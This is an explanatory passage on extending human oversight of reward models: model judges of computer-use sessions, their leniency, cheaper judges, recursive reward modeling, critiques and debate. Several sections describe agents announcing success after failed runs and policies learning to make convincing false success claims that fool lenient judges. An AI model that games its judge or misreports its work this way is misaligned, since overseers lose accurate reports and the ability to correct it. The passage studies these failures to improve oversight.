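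These labels have to come from outside the training loop. In the experiments by Oh and colleagues, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons with the starting model when scored by the weak reward model used to train them, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10%. Benchmarks are therefore a cheap way to detect problems between human checks, although a policy can also become less helpful without losing any accuracy on them.

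Disagreement among reward models may give an earlier warning. A developer can train several on the same labels and track how much their scores differ on new outputs. If the models agree on the original policy's answers but disagree on the current one's, the policy has probably moved beyond what the labels cover. Melikidze and colleagues measure uncertainty this way, but they use it to choose pairs and did not test it as a warning. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because models trained on the same labels can make the same mistake. The models in that study also shared most of their network, which makes common errors more likely.

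A falling approval rate does not by itself show which labels to buy. Testing the reward model against fresh human labels, on both old and new outputs, narrows down the cause:

- If it predicts the labels poorly even on old outputs, it needs more or better labels, or a larger model. Retraining on half the data helps to tell these apart. If the full set does clearly better than half, more labels of the same kind should help.
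- If it does well on old outputs and poorly on new ones, the labels are out of date. The developer should buy labels on the current policy's outputs, or go back to an earlier copy and stop there.
- If it predicts the evaluators well on both but experts reject the answers it favours, the evaluators share a blind spot, which more of their labels would not fix.

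## Extending human judgement with AI models

Buying more labels does not help when evaluators share a blind spot, and may be unaffordable even when they judge well. AI models can reduce the cost by labeling outputs in place of people. They can also help people notice what they would otherwise miss, for example by summarizing a long document or pointing out a possible mistake. The same language model can do either job, but a model judge's errors go straight into the reward, while an evaluator who gets bad advice still has a chance to notice.

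### Labels from model judges

In 2022 researchers at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a language model criticizes outputs according to written principles. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) credits them with the first use of reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Their reward model learned from a language model's judgements of which answers were less harmful and people's judgements of which were more helpful.

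Developers now use model judges in two ways. Some train a reward model on a judge's labels. Others have the judge score every output during training, so that they do not depend on a reward model trained only on the early policy's outputs. This requires a judge call for every output, but each call is cheap. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) lists April 2026 prices of $0.60 per million input tokens for Kimi K2.5 and $5.00 for Claude Opus 4.6. At those prices, 5,000 input tokens would cost between 0.3 and 2.5 cents, while a lawyer's comparison costs at least $4.

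Model judges have their own biases. Unell and colleagues cite earlier research that found judges favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, because it is longer, or because they wrote it themselves. Swapping the order of two answers exposes the first bias without human help. The other two are harder to detect because a longer answer or the judge's own answer is sometimes better, and only an independent label can show when it is not.

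Training against a judge can also lead to over-optimization, as with any reward model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies with small judges of 1.7 billion parameters and rescored the results with a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. All the policies eventually earned very high rewards from the judge used in training. When that judge did not reason before scoring, the larger model's scores fell very low. Judges that reasoned first produced a better policy at its peak, but its quality still declined as training continued. Because the rescoring was also done by a model, the experiment cannot show how people would have rated these policies.

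### Testing judges on computer sessions

Sun and colleagues, whose labelling hours appeared in the cost estimates above, provide the most detailed comparison of model judges with careful human labels. Their benchmark, OSReward, consists of those 1,019 computer sessions. The agents ran on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models, so the sessions differ in how the agents work and how they fail.

Three annotators judged each trajectory, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The annotators counted even a correct answer as a failure if the agent had not obtained or verified it on the computer. By these standards, 43% of the trajectories succeeded.

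Sun and colleagues then tested 27 models as judges. Each judge read the agent's thoughts and actions, saw the last five screenshots and answered "success" or "fail". Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 89.7% of its verdicts correct. This is close to the 90% that the researchers describe as a common working standard for a reward used in training.

Accuracy fell sharply on a subset of 284 hard trajectories, which came mostly from those that had divided the annotators. The best judge was right on 69.7% and the average judge on 52%. About 70% of these trajectories were failures, so a program that always answered "fail" would have matched the best judge. The shares of successes accepted and failures caught are therefore more informative than overall accuracy:

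| Judge | Correct, all trajectories | Correct, hard subset | Hard successes accepted | Hard failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 67.3% | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 59.5% | 47.7% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 39.4% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 31.1% | 98.8% | 1.5% |

The best of these judges dates from May 2026, so newer models may do better. The subset is also harder than a typical batch of trajectories, because the researchers chose cases people had found difficult and included more failures.

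Most judges were too lenient. Overall, they accepted failed runs three times as often as they rejected successful ones, and the ratio was still about two to one for the strongest judges. Every judge's most common error was accepting an unfinished task as complete, which accounted for two-thirds of all errors.

This probably happened because the judges relied on the agent's own account of its work. When Sun and colleagues removed the text of the agent's thoughts and actions, accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average and 22.7% of verdicts changed. Showing a different selection of screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a point. An agent that announces success after a failed run therefore gives the judge misleading evidence in the text the judge relies on most. Failures visible only on the screen were the hardest to catch.

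Changing how the judges were run helped little. More reasoning improved the weak judges by a few points but hardly changed the best ones. A majority vote of the top three judges beat the best single judge by only about one point, because they tended to fail on the same trajectories. At least one judge in the pool gave the right verdict on 99% of trajectories, but a vote cannot identify which judge that is. The researchers suggest telling judges explicitly to check whether the task is complete, but they did not test this.

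AI judges were even worse at grading how well a successful run had gone. The best judge averaged only 63.5% across efficiency and how well the actions matched the instruction, on a score that weights each grade equally. Judges gave most runs the top grade for matching the instruction. A developer who wants to reward careful work as well as task completion would have to rely more on people.

### Why leniency does more harm in training

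In an evaluation, a lenient judge makes every agent look better than it is, but the ranking can survive. The measured success rate is

measured rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

where s is the true success rate, a is the share of successes that the judge accepts and b is the share of failures it accepts. Over all 1,019 trajectories, Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 99.8% of successes and 53.7% of failures. If those rates held for new agents, one that truly succeeded 20% of the time would appear to succeed 63% of the time, and one with a true rate of 40% would appear to reach 72%. The better agent still ranks first. A developer who knows a and b from a human-labelled sample can also solve the equation for the true rate.

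In training, each verdict becomes the reward for one run, and rewarded runs become more likely. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts and 200 succeed. Qwen3-VL-30B would reward about 200 successes and 430 failures, so 68% of the rewarded runs would be failures. Even Claude Opus 4.8 would reward 182 successes and 89 failures, so about a third of its rewards would go to failures. This share is highest early in training, when successes are rare.

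When a judge rejects a successful run, the policy misses a chance to learn from it, whereas accepting a failed run teaches the policy to fail in the same way again.

The value of b also changes during training. The failed runs that earn a reward will often be those that convincingly claim success, so the policy can learn to make such claims whether or not it has finished the task. The judge then accepts a larger share of failures, and a correction based on the original sample no longer works. An evaluation avoids this problem as long as nobody trains the agent on its verdicts.

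Random inconsistency is a smaller version of the same problem. Running a judge twice on the same trajectory, with some randomness in its answers, changed 6–9% of verdicts. These changes largely cancel out when averaged over a benchmark, but in training they can still give a single trajectory the wrong reward.

### Cheaper judges without new human labels

Judging the benchmark's 1,019 trajectories once cost about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $45 with GPT-5.5. Sun and colleagues calculate that a modest training run of 200 updates, with 16 attempts at each of 16 tasks per update, needs 51,200 verdicts. They estimate that these would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 with GPT-5.5, although the benchmark cost implies about $5,000 for Claude Opus 4.8. At 47 minutes per finished label, people would need about 40,000 hours to judge the same number of attempts.

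To reduce the cost, they trained two smaller judges called OS-Shepherd, with 9 billion and 35 billion parameters. The procedure had four steps:

1. Agents from five model families produced a large new collection of trajectories, which the researchers combined with public ones.
2. Several strong judges assessed the trajectories, seeing different numbers of screenshots. This produced 321,631 verdicts.
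3. The researchers kept a trajectory only if the verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges dissented. About 85% of the trajectories passed.
4. The small models learned to reproduce the verdicts and the reasoning behind them from about 96,600 examples. Reinforcement learning then concentrated on failed runs that looked successful.

The 9-billion-parameter version judged 86.1% of the benchmark correctly, compared with 76.7% for the Qwen model it started from. On the hard subset, accuracy rose from 39.4% to 60.2%. Much of that gain came from the model becoming stricter on a set made up mostly of failures. It caught 57.6% of hard failures, up from 14.1%, but accepted only 66.3% of successes, down from 97.7%. The average of these two shares, which answering "fail" more often does not raise by itself, rose 6 points, from 55.9% to 61.9%.

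The change is still valuable when the model's verdicts are used as a reward. In the example with 1,000 attempts, failures would make up 39% of the rewarded runs, compared with 62% for the original Qwen model. The 51,200 verdicts would cost about $68. The larger version did slightly better on the hard subset but no better overall.

The improvement also carried over to three older benchmarks that use human-written checking programs. OS-Shepherd agreed with these programs more often than any other open model on OSWorld and AndroidWorld, which test agents on desktop computers and phones. However, the programs themselves can be wrong.

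Filtering by agreement cannot remove an error that all the judges share. If every strong judge accepts the same failed run, it enters the training set as a success. The filter also discards the ambiguous cases from which a model might learn the most. OS-Shepherd needed no new human labels for training, but relied on the human-labelled benchmark to reveal the leniency and show that training had reduced it. A developer who copies the method for another kind of work would need a similar test set.

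### Transferring preferences from text to images

Labels for one kind of data can sometimes replace labels for another. Text comparisons are plentiful, but image and video comparisons are scarce. In *MSRL*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) first trained a reward model to judge text, then extended it to images in stages.

The reward model writes out its reasoning before naming the better answer. It earns a reward of 1 if its choice matches the recorded label and another 1 if its output follows the required format. In the later stages of training, it also earns 0.2 for correctly naming the type of task. Because the labels are treated as correct, fixed rules can compute these rewards, even though no such rules exist for judging which answer is better.

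The model first trained on 40,000 text examples that included explanations, then went through reinforcement learning on 400,000 text comparisons. Next, it trained on 20,000 comparisons of images and videos, with each image or video replaced by a caption written by GPT-5 so that the model could practise the new task in text. It then learned to reach the same judgements from the images and videos themselves, and trained on another 20,000 comparisons that kept the originals.

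Wang and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way with one trained on the same multimodal data without the text stage. Accuracy rose from 66.6% to 75.9% on a test of answers about images, from 70.2% to 75.7% on generated images and from 68.3% to 81.4% on generated videos. On the first test, removing the text stage lowered the score by 7.1 points, while removing the final stage with real pictures lowered it by 3.3. Using 5,000 comparisons instead of 20,000 in the final stage still gave substantial improvements.

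The new model's gain depends on which model it is compared with. An older type of reward model, which outputs a score without reasoning, reached 72.3% on generated images, only 3.4 points below the new model. On another benchmark of image judgements, the new model scored 80.5%, while Gemini 3 Pro, a general model with no special training for the task, scored 91.1%.

Transfer works best for qualities that text and pictures share, such as whether an answer addresses the question, and probably works less well for flaws that exist only in pictures. If a picture of a woman with an extra finger is captioned "a woman waving", neither the text comparisons nor the captioned ones can teach the model to penalize the finger. People still have to label pictures, but a developer could direct them to the flaws that captions leave out.

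### Sending disputed cases to people

A developer can also let models label the easy items and have people label only the rest. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) applies this idea using only models. A reward model that needs little compute handles most comparisons and passes those it is uncertain about to a stronger model. A human expert could judge the uncertain comparisons instead, but each one would cost much more.

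He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tested how to use a few hours of expert time. Their task was to label what tutors do in maths lessons, using 29 types of teaching move and a category for none of them. Six models from different companies first labelled 6,595 remarks, following an early version of the experts' written instructions. The researchers measured disagreement on each remark as

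D = −Σ p × log₂(p) / log₂(n)

where p is the share of models that chose a given label and n is the number of models. If all six agree, D is 0. If five choose one label and one chooses another, D is 0.25; an even split between two labels gives 0.39, and six different labels give 1.

Two experts then labelled 120 disputed remarks and explained their choices, without seeing what the models had said. A language model used the explanations to rewrite the instructions, and the six models applied the new version to 4,032 other remarks that the experts had already labelled:

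| How the instructions were revised | Time per expert | Accuracy of the models' labels |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | – | 53.4% |
| Model alone | – | 53.1% |
| Experts edited a model's revisions | 0.9 hours | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answered a model's questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts labelled disputed cases and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts revised the instructions over six months | About 300 hours | 57.8% |

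The experts' time helped little when they edited what a model had written and much more when they judged real cases. But the comparison with six months of work overstates the time saved, because the same two experts had already finished the long project and drew on what they had learned from it during their 2.8 hours, and because the 300 hours included labelling thousands of remarks. The study also covers only one project, and a third of the final labels were still wrong. He and colleagues did not train a reward model, so it is unclear how much better a policy would become.

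*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes HyPER, a similar method by Miranda and colleagues for reward model comparisons. HyPER predicts how good a reward model would be after training on different mixtures of human and model labels, then picks a mixture. Their experiments covered reward models and best-of-N selection but not policies trained with reinforcement learning. The paper's own approach assigns a limited amount of human labelling to selected comparisons and evaluates the result by how well it serves people with different preferences. A router that divides comparisons between humans and a model based only on average accuracy could leave a minority's preferences to a model that predicts them badly.

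Difficult cases can sometimes go to people who are not experts. In the benchmark used by *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), an AI model outperforms ordinary raters on most items, so the paper's router sends items to the model by default. The router's main purpose is to find the small set of items on which people with internet access but no special knowledge clearly do better.

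Disagreement between models helps find errors only if the models make different mistakes. In the computer sessions, the strongest judges often failed together, so a router that relied on their disagreements would miss many of their errors. Adding weaker or stricter judges would expose more errors but also create disputes over trajectories that the best judges had assessed correctly. People therefore need to label a random sample of the items on which the models agree, as well as the disputed ones, so that the developer can estimate how many unanimous labels are wrong.

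### Recursive reward modeling

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling to keep people in charge of tasks they cannot judge alone. People first train simple assistants, then use them to judge a more capable system, which may later help people judge an even more capable one.

Their example is a policy that writes fantasy novels. At 250 words a minute, two novels of 100,000 words take more than 13 hours to read, so each comparison is very expensive. The method would divide the work as follows:

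1. People train assistants for narrower jobs, such as summarizing the plot, checking grammar, tracing how characters develop and assessing the flow of the prose. Each assistant has its own reward model, which learns from human judgements of that job.
2. The writing policy produces novels.
3. The assistants examine each novel and report to the evaluator.
4. The evaluator uses the reports to decide which novel is better. These labels train the reward model for novels, which then trains the writing policy.

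If the evaluator spends 48 minutes per novel on the reports and some sample passages, comparing two novels takes 96 minutes instead of 800. This saves about 11.7 hours per comparison, but training the assistants also takes evaluators' time. Suppose the plot summarizer needs 5,000 comparisons of chapter summaries, at 25 minutes each because the evaluator has to read the chapter. This training would take about 2,080 hours, which the developer would recover after roughly 180 comparisons of novels. Training the other assistants would raise that number.

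The method depends on the assistants' jobs being easier than the main task. Most educated people could check whether a summary fits a chapter. Checking the summary of a whole novel is harder because it again requires reading the book, so that job might need its own assistants.

The reports also have to cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks whether the plot copies an existing novel, the policy can plagiarize without losing reward. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model propose how to divide the evaluation and another point out what the proposal omits.

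They extend their earlier analogy with complexity theory to explain why recursion could reach harder tasks. Ordinary reward modeling resembles asking whether there is an output x that passes the check. With an assistant, the question becomes whether there is an output x that withstands every objection y the assistant raises. Each further level adds an alternation between proposing and responding. Nearly every formal statement that interests mathematicians can be written with a finite number of these alternations, which suggests that the method could cover a wide range of tasks. But the analogy assumes that every participant performs its role well.

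Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors accumulate from one level to the next. A simple model shows what is at stake. Let e be the error rate at each level, and suppose

e(next level) = c × e(this level) + f

where c is how strongly an assistant's errors carry over and f is the new error added at each level. With f at 4% and no errors at the start, a c of 0.5 gives an error rate of 7.8% after five levels, and the rate never exceeds 8%. With a c of 1.2, it reaches 30% after five levels and keeps growing.

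Nobody knows the value of c for real tasks, and it may differ between levels. Leike and colleagues mention ways to lower it, such as using several assistants or training some to look for mistakes. To help measure c, a developer could have people judge a small sample at each level without assistance, with as much time as they need, and compare their labels with the assisted ones. This would work for novels, which a person can read in full, but not for tasks that nobody can judge unaided.

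### Written critiques and debate

The simplest form of assistance is a written critique, in which a model lists possible flaws in an output for the evaluator to check. If the model flags a possible contradiction between clauses 2 and 40 of a 40-clause contract, the evaluator can read just those two clauses instead of the whole contract.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarizes the main experiments. Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that critiques written by models helped people notice flaws in summaries and in model-written code. The models also reported problems that did not exist, which wastes evaluators' time and can lead them to change a correct label to a wrong one. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models write better critiques but produce outputs that are harder to criticize. Whether critiques keep up with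 more capable policies therefore depends on which effect grows faster.

A single adviser can also mislead evaluators. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, evaluators read one model's argument for one answer, an arrangement called consultancy, and made more mistakes after training made the arguments more persuasive. Debate adds a second model that argues for the opposite answer, in the hope that each model will expose the other's errors.

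Evidence that AI assistance improves human judgement is mixed. Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who consulted a model outperformed both the model alone and unaided people on two question-answering tests. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested for the same advantage on topics where participants were unlikely to know anything relevant that the model didn't. In two studies, its interventions produced no overall improvement.

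As models become more accurate, their answers become harder to improve on, and people need better reasons to override them. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a person overrides 15 of its answers. If the person picks those 15 at random, on average 13.5 correct answers become wrong and 1.5 wrong ones become right, so accuracy falls to 78%. The person improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides fall on the model's 10 mistakes.

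*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with consultancy on claims about COVID-19, using judges with differing beliefs about the disease. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time with debate. Model judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%, which seems to favour replacing human judges with models over assisting them. However, COVID-19 is widely discussed online, so many of the answers may have been in the models' training data.

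*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used a design that controls for prior knowledge in both people and models. People corrected their mistakes after debates, but weaker model judges did not. People who were less confident at first benefited more, and judgements that people held confidently after the debate were more reliable. A developer could therefore accept labels that people give confidently after a debate and send the others to a second evaluator.

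*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that model judges did benefit from debate, but it measured something different. It compared labels given after a debate with labels given after consultancy or with no argument, whereas the experiment above tested whether judges correct their own earlier answers. A judge could give better labels with debate than with consultancy and still rarely change its mind. The tasks and models may also explain the different results.

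The benefit of using AI models to extend human judgement probably shrinks as the gap in ability between the overseer and the supervised system grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes 2025 research that compared four kinds of oversight game. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, but success rates fell in all four games as the supervised system became stronger.

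Critiques and debate save fewer human labels than model judges do, because a person still makes every decision, but they can make each label more accurate or quicker to give. To test this, a developer needs to compare assisted and unassisted groups of evaluators on items with known answers. The test should include items that the model gets wrong, because a model that is usually right will raise average accuracy even if people have stopped checking its answers.

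### Whether a small human set is enough

Some researchers hold that a small, careful set of human labels is enough to anchor a much larger set of model labels. The best support for this view comes from OS-Shepherd, where 1,019 human-labelled trajectories were enough to find a serious bias in model judges and to show that a cheap judge had less of it. Unell and colleagues found that choosing test items carefully reduced the human labels needed to check a judge by 32.5%, so 675 labels could replace 1,000.

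Small sets of human comparisons can be useful even when people disagree. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, collected 1,130 comparisons of plans for repairing damage an AI agent had done, such as installing malicious software. On 130 pairs that two people judged, agreement was low (kappa of 0.15), which the researchers attribute to differing priorities. They trained a reward model on the comparisons and used it to choose among an agent's candidate plans.

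In human evaluations, this agent, which chose plans with a reward model, scored 45 Elo points above one that used a rubric and 120 points above one that used neither. On the usual chess scale, those gaps correspond to winning about 56% and 67% of comparisons. Judging a written plan is much easier than judging a full computer session, which helps explain how the researchers could collect the labels. But the reward model only selected from existing plans. Reinforcement learning would have given the policy more opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors.

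The opposing view is that the judge and the policy may share errors, which go unnoticed where people cannot check. The two models may have learned from similar text or be versions of the same model. If both treat an outdated legal rule as current, the policy will use it in a memo and the judge will approve the memo. A human-labelled test set reveals the error only if it includes such a memo and the lawyer who labels it knows the current rule.

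A consistent judge can still be wrong, because it can repeat the same mistake every time. For this reason, *Reliability without Validity* compares its 21 judges with human labels and tests their consistency and bias separately. The method of Unell and colleagues has a related weakness. It chooses test items based on how models agree with each other, and assumes that this agreement is a good guide to how the judge agrees with people. That assumption is least safe when models share an error that people don't make.

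Rare errors are also hard to measure with a small set. If people check 300 randomly chosen verdicts and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 512 wrong verdicts in a training run with 51,200. The policy can then make those errors more common by repeating whatever was rewarded, so the set needs new examples as training continues.

When people can reach the right answer with enough effort, the two sides agree more than they seem to. Annotators disagreed about the hard computer sessions, but longer review settled the disagreements, and the resulting labels revealed an error common to nearly all the judges. In such cases, a developer can buy a few expensive labels and use them to check many cheap ones. The expensive labels should come from people who have the full record, plenty of time and, where tests show that it helps, critiques or a debate.

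The disagreement is real for work that even assisted experts cannot judge reliably. Human labels cannot be used to check the model labels for such work, because nobody knows which human labels are right. Agreement among several models is some evidence that a label is correct, but it is weakest when the models have learned from the same sources. Later outcomes may provide an answer, as they can for a software fix that runs for months. Until then, the developer has no independent way to tell whether a policy's high score from a model judge reflects good work.
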